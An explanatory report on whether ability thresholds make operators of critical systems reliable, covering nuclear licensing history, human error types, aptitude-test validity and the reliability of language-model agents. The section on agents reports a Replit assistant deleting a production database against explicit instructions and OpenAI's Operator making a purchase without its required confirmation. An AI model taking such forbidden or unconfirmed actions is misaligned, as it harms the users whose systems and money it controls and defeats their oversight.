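# Can an ability threshold make the operators of critical systems reliable, and does the answer apply to language models?

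## What reliability means for an operator, a crew and a language model

A critical system is one whose failure can kill people, cause large losses or cut off an essential service. Examples include nuclear reactors, air traffic control and the production databases that banks and hospitals run on. Some people propose limiting access to staff above a set level of intelligence or skill. Others answer that everyone makes mistakes, and that organisations keep their systems safe through trust, knowledge of the context and layers of checks. The dispute has extended to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, since companies began letting them change code and manage databases. Their errors may follow different patterns from human errors.

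The United States had to settle a version of this question in 1955. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had opened the way to commercial nuclear power and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to license reactor operators. The AEC had not wanted the job. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had argued that plant owners should train and monitor their own operators. Senator John Bricker replied that pulling the wrong lever might concern the public as well as the company, and Congress sided with him. The AEC then kept its role as small as it could, according to *Operator Licensing History (1954 - 1994)*, a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work. Applicants had to pass a test and a medical examination. Harold Price, who directed the regulatory staff, followed the model of pilot licensing, in which officials examined competence and health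 and left it to management to "determine if he is reliable and trustworthy". These requirements stood for about fifteen years before regulators began to tighten them.

Price's division of labour separates qualities that the phrase "a good operator" combines. Ability is what a person or a model can do at its best, as measured by a test. For people, the usual measure is general mental ability, the factor behind IQ scores. Reliability is how consistently a person, crew or model performs correctly across repeated tasks and changing conditions. Trustworthiness is whether someone keeps to the rules and reports honestly when nobody is checking. An examiner can test ability in an afternoon, but reliability takes many shifts to observe. The early licensing rules took some account of this by letting operators renew their two-year licences with evidence of safe and competent work, without sitting the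 test again.

An operator is anyone, or any model, with the power to act on a critical system and not merely to watch it. A threshold is a fixed minimum score or qualification below which a person gets no access; the pass mark on the AEC's test was one. How much a threshold achieves depends on the test's validity, the correlation between test scores and later performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If the relation is a straight line, and if both quantities count standard deviations from the average, then

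expected performance = validity × test score.

If a test had a validity of 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, candidates who scored two standard deviations above average, roughly the top 2 per cent, would on average perform one standard deviation above average in the job. Individual performance would vary widely around that forecast. With bell-shaped distributions, about one in eight candidates with that score would perform worse than the average applicant.

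### Slips, mistakes and violations

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason sorted errors by asking whether the person intended to act, then whether the actions went as planned, and then whether the plan was good enough to reach its goal. An error in carrying out a good plan is a slip, or a lapse if the person forgot a step. A mistake is a faulty plan carried out as intended. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the same division, and its *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) has a separate category for violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule or procedure.

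A clear case of a slip occurred at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in the early hours of 9 June 1985. The reactor had shut down after a fault in the water supply to its steam generators. An operator saw the water levels falling and decided, with his supervisor's agreement, to start the emergency supply early. He knew exactly what he was supposed to do, but on a panel of five identical pairs of buttons at about knee height, he pressed the top pair instead of the fourth. The top pair signalled a broken steam line, so the control system, as designed, cut both generators off from the emergency water. His supervisor corrected the error about a minute later, but pumps and valves that had failed for other reasons still kept the water from flowing.

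In March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and let large volumes of coolant escape from the reactor. The operators misread the signs. When the emergency cooling system started up as designed, they reduced its flow to a trickle, and by the time anyone recognised the leak the reactor was beyond repair. The crew made a mistake, in that their actions went as planned but the plan rested on a false diagnosis. Many mistakes come from applying a rule that has worked before. HSE gives the example of an operator who expected a tank to take about 30 minutes to fill. He ignored the high-level alarms because he thought the tank could not be full yet, but a wider pipe than usual was feeding it, and it overflowed.

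The example of a violation comes from another Pennsylvania plant, Peach Bottom. On 31 March 1987 the NRC shut down one of the plant's reactors after discovering that operators and shift supervisors routinely slept on duty. Over at least five months they had also read magazines, played video games and held rubber-band fights in the control room. The agency blamed management failures and a lack of professionalism, and saw no reason to revise its rules on operator qualifications. Peach Bottom is not typical, though. According to HSE, most violations are well-meant shortcuts by people trying to get the job done, and sabotage is rare.

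These categories matter because the remedies differ. Slips happen in practised tasks that need little conscious attention, so HSE holds that training cannot eliminate them, but better design can make them rarer and easier to undo. HSE recommends training as the main remedy for mistakes. For violations, it recommends practical rules, explanations of why the rules exist and a better chance of detection. A test of ability might therefore predict one kind of error well and another hardly at all. HSE also warns that some errors are hard to classify, since the same event can look like a slip or a mistake depending on what the person was thinking.

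### How errors add up

Engineers who assess the risk of a plant need a number for the human part of it. The human error probability is the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task on one attempt. With a probability *p* and *n* attempts,

expected errors = *n* × *p*

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The second formula assumes that the attempts are independent. A control room whose staff perform 1,000 actions a day and get 999 in every 1,000 right would average one error a day and seven a week. The chance of a day without errors would be about 37 per cent, and the chance of a week without errors about 1 in 1,100, or one such week in roughly two decades. If the error probability were halved, the staff would still make three or four errors in an average week. To average one error a year, they would need an error probability below 3 in a million.

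Most of those errors would do no harm. Reason points out that the circumstances largely determine the consequences. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, while a similar slip at a reactor's controls can contribute to a catastrophe. Circumstances also affect the probability of an error. A condition that raises or lowers it, such as time pressure or a poor display, is called a performance shaping factor. An NRC team analysed an event at the Crystal River 3 plant that involved a misleading display. On 8 December 1991, a valve had stuck partly open while its indicator lights showed it closed. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system fell, the reactor shut down, and an operator bypassed the automatic emergency safeguards for about six minutes as the pressure continued to drop.

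For a crew, the errors that matter are the ones nobody catches in time. If a colleague checks each of the 7,000 weekly actions and overlooks one error in ten, the seven expected errors fall to 0.7 uncaught errors a week. But if the colleague reads the same faulty display, or has learned the same wrong rule, he may overlook nine in ten, and then 6.3 of the seven get through. This effect is called dependence, the degree to which one error makes a second more likely, whether by the same or another person or model. At Davis-Besse, the supervisor quickly saw what the operator had done. At Three Mile Island, the crew shared a misreading, so having several people in the room gave little protection.

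### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws (or "samples") one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If the model gives one continuation a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, about one run in ten will take the less likely one, and every later token will build on that choice. Sampling is the main reason the same request can produce different answers.

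Users can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the output should repeat exactly. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test by the AI company Thinking Machines, which asked the model Qwen3 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

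The answers vary because computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two have almost equal probabilities. After Thinking Machines replaced the routines responsible with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

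Variation of this kind is not necessarily an error. Queens is part of New York City, so both birthplaces were right, and a model that always gives the same answer can be wrong every time. But in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, small rounding differences in the early tokens can grow into different lines of reasoning and change the accuracy of the result, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

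Researchers can therefore study a model's reliability by giving it the same request a thousand times, each time from the same starting state. They cannot do this with a person, who would remember the earlier attempts and get bored.

### When the model acts

An agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. Typically, the model writes a command, such as one to search a website or alter a database. The surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A reader can catch a mistake in a chat before acting on it, but a wrong command may take effect at once. In July 2025 a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Earlier that year a newspaper columnist asked OpenAI's agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs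 for delivery, and it bought some for $31.43 without the confirmation that OpenAI's safeguard required.

Both cases appear in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which borrows its idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields with long experience of dangerous machinery. The paper divides reliability into consistency (whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task), robustness (whether it copes when a tool fails or a user words the request differently), predictability (whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong) and safety (how bad the damage is when it fails). Predictability includes calibration, the match between how confident a person or model is and how often they are right. A well-calibrated forecaster who claims 90 per cent confidence is right nine times in ten.

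An average score hides much of this. Two agents may each fail on one task in ten, but a manager can give the problem tasks to people only if the agent always fails on the same recognisable ones. Rabanser and colleagues treat all four properties as separate from capability, and how well current models do on them has to be measured. Even two successful runs may differ in a way that matters. An agent that fills orders might check the stock before charging the customer's card on one run and charge the card first on the next, so an interruption halfway through would leave a different problem to clean up in each case.

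Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If any wrong step spoils the task, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a task of 100 independent steps only about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will complete the task about 90 per cent of the time. Agents that notice and repair their own errors will do better than this, as people do.

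It is harder to say whether the human categories of error fit an agent. The Replit deletion resembles a violation, since the instructions forbade it. But Reason's questions start from what the person intended, and an investigator examining an agent has the instructions, the text it produced and the commands it issued. People disagree about whether any of these reveals an intention, or whether the agent had one.

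## The case for admitting only people above a set level of ability

The argument for a threshold starts from the work left to people in critical systems, where automatic controls and written procedures handle most of the routine. An operator's judgement matters most when instrument readings conflict or the procedure does not fit the event, because the operator then has to work out what is happening from incomplete evidence.

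Supporters add that more able people do this better because they learn a complicated system faster and see sooner when a familiar explanation is wrong. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours makes a general version of this claim in *Intelligence matters more than you think for career success*. It says that people with high general mental ability can more easily go beyond what they know about a job and judge unfamiliar situations, and that ability and performance are more closely correlated in complex jobs than in simple ones.

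Testing is also cheap and puts nothing at risk, whereas an employer who wants to watch candidates at work must first give them access to the controls.

The last premise is that one person can do great damage. In most jobs, the employer loses some output until somebody notices a poor recruit. At a reactor, a single wrong decision may destroy the plant, so supporters accept that a threshold will turn away many good candidates to keep out a few bad ones. American regulators now apply the same reasoning to relax licensing where safety depends less on operators. Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Some new designs meet the safety criteria without any human action in an accident. At those plants, "generally licensed" operators replace the individually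 licensed ones, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 people apply, that the ten weakest performers among them would be unsafe, and that the test has a validity of 0.5. If scores and performance both follow bell curves and the employer admits only those who score above the average, it will on average turn away 50 people, of whom about eight would have been unsafe and 42 would have done the job adequately. Between one and two of the 50 people admitted would still be unsafe. The share of unsafe operators falls from 10 per cent to about 3, a large gain, but the employer turns away about five adequate candidates for every unsafe one.

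Even if all four premises are true, they don't quite establish that a threshold is needed. If performance rises in a straight line with test scores, each extra point brings the same expected improvement, so no particular score is the obvious place for a cut-off. An employer could instead rank the applicants, or let long experience make up for a lower score. To justify a fixed minimum, supporters need either to show that below some level nothing else compensates for missing ability, or to argue that managers who are short of staff will bend any rule that leaves them discretion.

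### An aptitude test for power plant operators

American electricity companies have a test of this kind, which employers can use to choose operators for nuclear, hydroelectric and fossil-fuel plants. *Plant Operator Selection System* (2001), a brochure for candidates from the industry's trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, describes the test. A session takes about two hours. The institute sponsored the research, and the Personnel Decisions Research Institute carried it out with 70 companies, gathering information from thousands of officials, supervisors and operators at hundreds of plants.

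| Test | What it measures | Questions | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Understanding of passages like those in training and safety manuals | 36 | 30 |
| Mechanical concepts | Grasp of mechanical principles shown in pictures | 44 | 20 |
| Mathematical usage, version 1 | Work with basic formulas supplied in the test | 18 | 7 |
| Mathematical usage, version 2 | Formula conversion, algebra and word problems | 46 | 17 |
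| Figural reasoning | Recognition of patterns in sets of pictures | 20 | 10 |

Each candidate takes one of the two mathematics versions. On every test except reading, candidates have half a minute or less per question, so speed counts as well as accuracy. Wrong answers carry no penalty. The four scores are combined into an index from 0 to 15, which Edison Electric Institute describes as a prediction of overall effectiveness in plant operations. Employers use the index to estimate a candidate's probability of success in the job.

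The brochure gives no pass mark, so one company could use the index as a threshold and another could weigh it with other factors. The battery does not test knowledge of reactors, which recruits learn later in training, and a high score does not guarantee that someone will follow rules or stay awake on a night shift. Employers screen for trustworthiness separately.

The United States armed forces apply minimum scores on a much larger scale. Applicants take the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which covers verbal and mathematical skills. The services reject those who score in the bottom tenth relative to a national sample of young adults, and set further minimum scores for particular specialties.

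### What the operators at Three Mile Island misread

Tests like these measure aptitude before training. Reactor operators take their licensing examination after training, and it tests what they have learned. The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 led the NRC to ask whether its examination was demanding enough.

The valve that stuck open sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stay liquid. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The operators assumed that the valve had closed, and coolant kept escaping for more than two hours.

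The crew also relied on the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the reactor held. In normal operation the two rise and fall together. But with a leak at the top of the pressurizer, the falling pressure let water in the reactor boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level rose while the reactor was losing coolant. The operators had learned in training to avoid filling the pressurizer completely, because a full one can no longer cushion changes in pressure. So when the emergency pumps started to deliver 1,000 gallons a minute, the crew cut the flow to less than 100. Much of the reactor's core was uncovered for long periods and overheated. If the crew had not cut the flow, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

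President Carter's commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that it would have been a minor incident without the human failures. According to the NRC history, the commission called the operators' training "greatly deficient" and found that even senior operators lacked the depth of understanding to deal with such a confusing situation. Supporters of a higher threshold can therefore argue that a person with a firmer grasp of how water and steam behave might have noticed that the pressure readings contradicted the crew's theory that the reactor had too much water.

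But these operators had comfortably passed the existing threshold. Licence candidates at Three Mile Island scored above the national average on the NRC's examinations, so a higher pass mark on the same papers might well have admitted the same crew. The crew also faced more than 100 alarms early in the accident, and the simulator used in their training could not reproduce a rising water level combined with falling pressure. Eighteen months earlier, a different crew had faced that combination at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that later had the push-button error, and they too had cut back the emergency cooling. Their reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and was not seriously damaged, and nobody warned the operators of similar plants. Since two crews made the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be something they shared, such as their training and instruments, than a fault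 in the individuals.

A candidate could fail the examination's section on emergency procedures and still qualify on their average score. According to the NRC history, Forrest Remick, a Pennsylvania State University administrator who had worked as an operator, trainer and examiner, complained in 1975 that courses concentrated on passing the test and relied too much on rote memory. This is a general problem with thresholds, because once a score decides who gets access, teachers have a reason to teach whatever raises the score.

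After the accident the NRC raised the overall pass mark from 70 to 80 per cent and required at least 70 per cent in every section, so candidates could no longer make up for a lower score in one section with high scores in others. The *Chronology of Significant Events in Operator Licensing Since Three Mile Island* records that a letter of March 1980 from Harold Denton, who directed the agency's reactor regulation, put the new mark into effect and added written papers on heat transfer, fluid flow and thermodynamics. The crew had needed those subjects, so the new papers probably did more to address their mistake than the higher pass mark did. The agency also required senior operators to have more experience and required more practice on simulators. Because it made these changes together, nobody can tell from later safety records how much the higher pass mark contributed.

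### The attempt to require a degree

Two NRC commissioners also wanted operators to have more formal education. In 1981 Victor Gilinsky proposed requiring a bachelor's degree or its equivalent for senior operators and shift supervisors. John Ahearne wanted degrees for ordinary reactor operators too. Both would have phased the requirement in. The industry objected, and the commissioners, who were uncertain themselves, asked a panel of six federal specialists in personnel management for advice. Only one of the six had experience in nuclear plant operations, because the NRC wanted a fresh perspective.

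The panel reported in March 1982 and argued strongly against the idea. It thought that few good graduates would want the job and that those who took it would soon leave. Plants would also lose able, experienced operators who had no degree, and would have fewer capable applicants to choose from. The panel also doubted that graduates would perform better, since the evidence from "similar, high vigilance, high stress occupations" did not show that they necessarily did. It recommended that each plant have a graduate "shift engineer" who would be on site for emergencies but would spend little time in the control room.

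The evidence remained limited over the next few years. Much of what is known about it comes from a submission that the law firm Bishop, Cook, Purcell & Reynolds (1989) wrote for eight electricity companies opposed to the degree rule. The firm chose its material to support their case, but it quoted official documents, some of which supported the other side. In a 1985 study, the Battelle research centres found that operators needed substantial college-level knowledge, but added that specialised training might provide it without a degree. The NRC's own staff had acknowledged in 1984 that there was no empirical evidence on whether operators with degrees handled plant emergencies better than those without. Real emergencies were too rare to show whether degrees helped.

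A dispute over experience in 1984 showed why some people distrust flexible standards. Early that year, 11 plants were within a few months of applying for operating licences, and experienced operators were scarce. In June the commissioners voted 3–2 to accept most of the industry's proposals. Operators would need at least one year of experience, not necessarily in a power plant, and senior operators would need two. Gilinsky dissented, calling it "a feeble approach". Supporters of fixed thresholds fear this kind of bargaining, but the episode also shows that a regulator under pressure can set a fixed number low.

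The NRC revived the degree proposal in 1986. From 1991, new applicants for a senior operator's licence would need a degree in engineering or physical science, while existing licence holders would be exempt. Of the 200 letters the NRC received, 195 opposed the proposal. The agency still published a formal proposal in December 1988, with two alternatives. One required senior operators to have a degree, and the other required shift supervisors to have a degree or an enhanced educational credential. Both also required three years' experience at a nuclear plant. The aim was to combine engineering expertise and operating experience in one person, who could then analyse a complicated accident as it happened.

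The companies' lawyers replied that a crew needs both qualities but that no single member needs both. They also cited a 1988 survey of operators by the firm KMC. Among licensed operators who already held technical degrees, those who expected the rule to make plants less safe outnumbered those who expected an improvement by three to one. Self-interest can't easily explain that answer, since a degree requirement would not have excluded these operators. They said graduates would leave shift work for ordinary daytime engineering jobs. Still, the survey measured only what operators expected, not how graduates performed.

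In 1987 the NRC imposed a new test on people already in the job by making its own examination a condition of renewing a licence. According to the *Chronology of Significant Events in Operator Licensing Since Three Mile Island*, highly experienced operators resigned or transferred rather than sit it, and industry representatives complained that the papers overemphasised theory and memorisation. The agency suspended the examinations because of the possible effect on safety and redesigned them. In 1994, after its staff had concluded that many failures reflected weak training programmes more than individual ability, it dropped the requirement that every operator pass an NRC examination to renew a licence. An exemption for existing operators, like the one in the 1986 proposal, would have prevented some of the resignations and transfers.

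The NRC withdrew the degree rule in August 1989. In its place, all the commissioners approved a policy statement encouraging companies to help operators earn degrees. According to NRC's *Issue 134*, the agency's summary of the question, they still believed that plants are safer when each shift has a team that combines academic knowledge with training and hands-on experience. Since 1985 the agency's policy had provided for a technical adviser on every shift. This could be a separate person with a degree or its equivalent, or a senior operator who filled both roles and held a degree or a professional engineer's licence. The educational threshold therefore remained only for the technical adviser.

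### The legal test in Griggs v. Duke Power

Duke Power, one of the eight companies behind the 1989 submission, had earlier defended an educational threshold of its own. In 1955 it began requiring a high-school diploma for most jobs at its Dan River power station in North Carolina. At that time it openly discriminated by race and employed Black workers only in the Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job anywhere else in the plant. It ended that racial policy in 1965. On 2 July that year, the day the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act took effect, it added two tests for new employees seeking jobs outside Labor, the Wonderlic Personnel Test of general intelligence and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. Existing employees without a diploma could later qualify for better jobs by passing both.

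The company set the pass marks near the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. Black applicants were far more likely to be excluded. In a separate case, the federal agency that enforces the law had found that 58 per cent of white candidates and 6 per cent of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the company's two.

Thirteen Black employees sued, and in 1971 the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in their favour. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a requirement that excluded Black workers and had not been shown to relate to the job was unlawful, even if the employer had good intentions. Duke Power had adopted its requirements without meaningfully studying whether they related to job performance. A vice-president testified that the company had expected them to improve the general quality of the workforce.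 Yet white employees who had joined before the diploma rule, and had neither a diploma nor a test score, continued to perform satisfactorily and win promotion. The Court held that a lawful test has to measure a candidate's fitness for the particular job and not "the person in the abstract".

The ruling left employers free to use tests that they could justify. Burger called testing procedures "obviously" useful and endorsed official guidelines that allowed job-related tests. The 1970 guidelines required data showing that a test predicted, or was significantly correlated with, important parts of the work. Supporters of thresholds can therefore answer the legal objection by validating their tests. The research behind the Plant Operator Selection System attempted this, even though the system's mechanical questions cover similar material to the Bennett test. With validation evidence for one job,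 a company may be able to defend a type of question that it could not defend for another job without such evidence.

A test is harder to validate when its purpose is to prevent rare disasters. A supporter could fairly object that the untested employees at Dan River had shown only that they could do ordinary work, which reveals little about how someone would diagnose a failing reactor. The same objection applies to a test validated against ordinary work. If its scores correlated strongly with everyday performance, that would support using it in hiring but would not show how much protection it gave in an emergency.

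A company that wanted to test software engineers before letting them change a production database would need similar evidence. Few companies employ enough database administrators to collect it alone, and the electricity companies pooled their research partly because they had the same problem. The evidence would in one respect be easier to collect than at a reactor, because the company could copy a database, introduce a fault and watch candidates try to repair it. It could later check the system's logs to see which of the engineers it admitted had made damaging changes.

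## How far higher ability lowers human error

The available studies use substitutes for error counts, such as supervisors' ratings, job tasks performed in front of an examiner, and performance in simulators. A direct study would compare the ability scores of several thousand operators with their errors over some years, but serious errors are too rare for that, and nobody records most of the harmless ones. Most of the available studies measure how well people do the whole job, and avoiding errors is only part of that.

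### The falling estimate of validity

For over two decades, the standard figure for the validity of general mental ability as a predictor of job performance was 0.51. The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published it in 1998, in a summary of earlier research. Later works have cited that summary more than 6,500 times. Schmidt and Hunter also argued in *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) that ability predicts performance within an occupation better than any other trait, and better than experience does.

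The estimate has since fallen twice. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the twentieth-century evidence and estimated the correlation at 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) covers only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before statistical corrections and 0.22 after. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that goes with variation in the scores, which is 26 per cent at 0.51, about 10 per cent at 0.31 and about 5 per cent at 0.22.

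Much of the disagreement is about the corrections. Supervisors' ratings are quite noisy, which hides part of the relation between ability and performance. To correct for this, researchers divide the raw correlation by the square root of the ratings' consistency, measured from 0 to 1. With a consistency of 0.60, the value Sackett and colleagues used in 2022, a raw correlation of 0.16 becomes 0.21.

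The disputed correction is for range restriction. Employees usually vary less in ability than the applicants they came from, because the employer has turned some applicants away, and a narrower range weakens the correlation. In the extreme case, if everyone hired had the same score, the scores could not predict anything. If *r* is the correlation among employees and *U* is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the employees', then

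corrected correlation = *rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)).

Hunter had estimated that the spread of scores among employees was 0.67 times the spread in the whole workforce, so *U* was about 1.5. Using that value raises a correlation of 0.31 to 0.44, so this step alone could account for most of the gap between 0.31 and 0.51.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, accept the formula but not how earlier researchers applied it. The formula suits a study that tests applicants and later measures the performance of those hired. But in about 80 per cent of the studies, researchers tested people already in the job, whom the employer had chosen by other means. The test had done little to narrow the range of scores in those studies, so a large correction inflated the result.

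Several psychologists objected. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argued that even employers who don't use a test select for ability through educational requirements and interviews, and that people gravitate towards jobs that match their ability. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, cited earlier findings in which the raw validity was 0.23 in studies that followed applicants and 0.21 in studies of existing employees, which suggests that the range of ability was about equally narrow in both. Sackett and colleagues replied that range restriction has a meaningful effect among existing employees when the original hiring method correlated above 0.70 with the test and the employer took at most one applicant in ten, which they thought implausible for the average study. The critics still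 disagree, and in 2025 several of them co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

The smaller correction looks more suitable for a plant considering a threshold, because the plant can choose only among the people who apply, and schooling and self-selection have already narrowed that group. Cucina and Hayes accept that validity may be lower when an employer selects from its own applicants and judges them by supervisors' ratings.

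A better reason to think that 0.22 is too low for a reactor operator is Salgado and Moscoso's (2019) finding that validity depends on how complex the job is. They analysed 630 samples of people who had taken the General Aptitude Test Battery, a careers-guidance test that American employment offices once used. Kulikowski criticises the 0.31 estimate for mixing simple and complex jobs. Validity also varies widely in the newer data. If the corrected validities follow a bell curve, about one setting in ten has a validity above 0.36 and one in ten has a validity below 0.08.

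Nobody has fully explained why the newer studies give lower figures. Sackett and colleagues report a suggestion that manufacturing jobs have become less common and teamwork more common, and that supervisors now give more weight to cooperation, which depends less on ability. Cucina and Hayes find the decline paradoxical because work has become more complex, which should have raised validity.

### Ratings and hands-on tests

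Cucina and Hayes also question whether supervisors' ratings are a good measure of performance. They report the following validities for four kinds of reasoning test, all corrected for noise and range restriction.

| Reasoning test | Supervisors' ratings | Work simulations | Training results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Quantitative | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Verbal | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
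| Logic-based | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The simulations were simplified and tested task performance and knowledge of procedures, so some of the agreement may come from similarity between the tests. Similarity is a weaker explanation for hands-on tests, in which an examiner watches someone do part of the job, such as repairing a radio, and ticks off each correct step. In data from four branches of the American military, the Armed Forces Qualification Test had a validity of 0.44 against hands-on tests, and combinations of aptitude tests reached 0.55.

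Cucina and Hayes report that, in a sample of 14,892 people, reasoning scores predicted accuracy in firing a handgun at a stationary target with a validity of 0.27, compared with 0.22 for overall job performance. Either reasoning matters more in target shooting than in most jobs, or supervisors' ratings leave out much of what people can do.

Sackett and colleagues think hands-on tests measure maximum performance, because most people try hard for the short time an examiner is watching. Ratings cover months of ordinary work and are closer to typical performance, which also depends on effort. Cucina and Hayes doubt that the difference is so clear, because participants who know the results are only for research may not try their hardest.

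Maximum performance is close to what this report calls ability, and typical performance is close to what it calls reliability, so it would not be surprising if a test of ability predicted maximum performance better than typical performance. Which figure matters depends on the danger. In an emergency a crew will probably give its full attention, so the hands-on figures are the better guide to how well its members diagnose a fault. The operators who slept on duty at Peach Bottom had a problem with typical performance, and a test of reasoning would have given much less warning of it.

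### Missile operators and communications teams

Two American military studies from 1992 came closer to counting failures. Both used scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which the services group by percentile into categories I (93 to 99), II (65 to 92), IIIA (50 to 64), IIIB (31 to 49) and IV (10 to 30).

Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators*, had 315 soldiers operate the Patriot missile system in simulated air battles. Of these, 218 served in Patriot units and 97 were students in advanced training. Winkler, Fernandez and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators*, tested three-person teams on field communications equipment. They randomly assigned soldiers to teams, with 84 teams from working units and 240 made up of recent graduates of the training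 course. Each team had to get a system working within a time limit, and many also had to find faults in a system.

The table gives the results the researchers' models predict for each category, as reported in Jennifer Kavanagh's RAND review, *Determinants of Productivity for Military Personnel* (2005). For the communications teams, the category is based on the team's average score.

| Predicted result | I | II | IIIA | IIIB | IV |
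|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot: defended assets hit, out of 28 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Patriot: hostile aircraft destroyed, out of 78 | 53 | 51 | 48 | 45 | 42 |
| Patriot: missiles used for 10 tactically correct kills | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
| Communications: working-unit teams that succeed (%) | 89 | 80 | 63 | 47 | 29 |
| Communications: graduate teams that succeed (%) | 76 | 60 | 40 | 25 | 13 |

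Higher scores went with better results on every line. In the Patriot study, a difference of one score category mattered at least as much as a year of experience or frequent simulator training. This is good evidence for supporters of a threshold, because the outcomes are objective and the tasks resemble work on a critical system.

The number of defended assets hit is the closest measure to an error count. It fell from 14 with category IV operators to 10 with category I operators, a drop of 29 per cent across almost the whole range of scores that the services accept. Operators in the top category still failed to protect more than a third of the assets. In one of the four scenarios, a battle involving a whole battalion, aptitude made no clear difference to the number of assets hit or to how efficiently the operators used their missiles.

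A simulator study can predict only the kinds of failure that its designers chose to score, and the outcomes above don't include shooting down friendly aircraft, the gravest kind of Patriot error in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American Patriot units made 11 engagements in that campaign. Nine stopped ballistic missiles, but the other two hit a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as missiles, killing three crew members.

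Aptitude had a larger effect on the communications teams. Among teams from working units, the chance of failure rose from 37 per cent for an average score in the middle of category IIIA to 53 per cent for one in the middle of IIIB. The figures for categories I and IV are less certain because few teams had averages that high or low, so those figures are extrapolated. Finding faults was harder. A team of graduates in category I had a 66 per cent chance of finding at least three faults and a 29 per cent chance of finding at least four. For a team in category IIIA, the chances were 29 and 8 per cent.

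The same data show that training and experience can also make a large difference. Working-unit teams in category IIIB succeeded 47 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for graduate teams in category IIIA, and RAND attributes the units' advantage mostly to experience. In the fault-finding task, the choice of course syllabus also had a significant effect. Based on the model's coefficients, switching syllabuses had about the same effect as a 22-percentile-point change in average aptitude, which is more than the distance between neighbouring categories in the middle of the scale. An army could therefore reduce failures by a similar amount by changing the course, without rejecting any applicants.

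### Reactor operators in China

The sample in *The Influence of Individual and Team Cognitive Ability* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2013) included almost every licensed control-room operator then working in China's nuclear industry. Of the 345 who agreed to take part, the researchers excluded 33 because they could not obtain the ratings for five teams. The remaining 312 were all men aged 20 to 40, with 2 to 15 years in the job, and belonged to 50 shift teams. They had 40 minutes to complete Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a test of general mental ability in which candidates find the missing part of each of 60 patterns.

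Team supervisors then rated how each operator had behaved over the previous three months, on a scale from 1 ("almost never") to 5 ("almost always"). Seven items covered task performance, such as "adequately completes assigned duties". Three covered safety compliance (following the rules and using protective equipment), and three covered safety participation (voluntary work to make the plant safer).

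Ability correlated with these ratings at between 0.20 and 0.25, close to the average of 0.22 for all jobs in recent studies. It was linked even to safety compliance, though one might expect rule-following to depend on motivation and hardly at all on ability. A test of reasoning may therefore help slightly to predict violations as well as mistakes. The ratings do not measure slips separately.

The operators' average score was 111, with a standard deviation of 10.5. On the usual IQ scale, the general population has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the operators scored higher and varied less. Correcting for their narrower range would raise the correlations to between 0.28 and 0.35.

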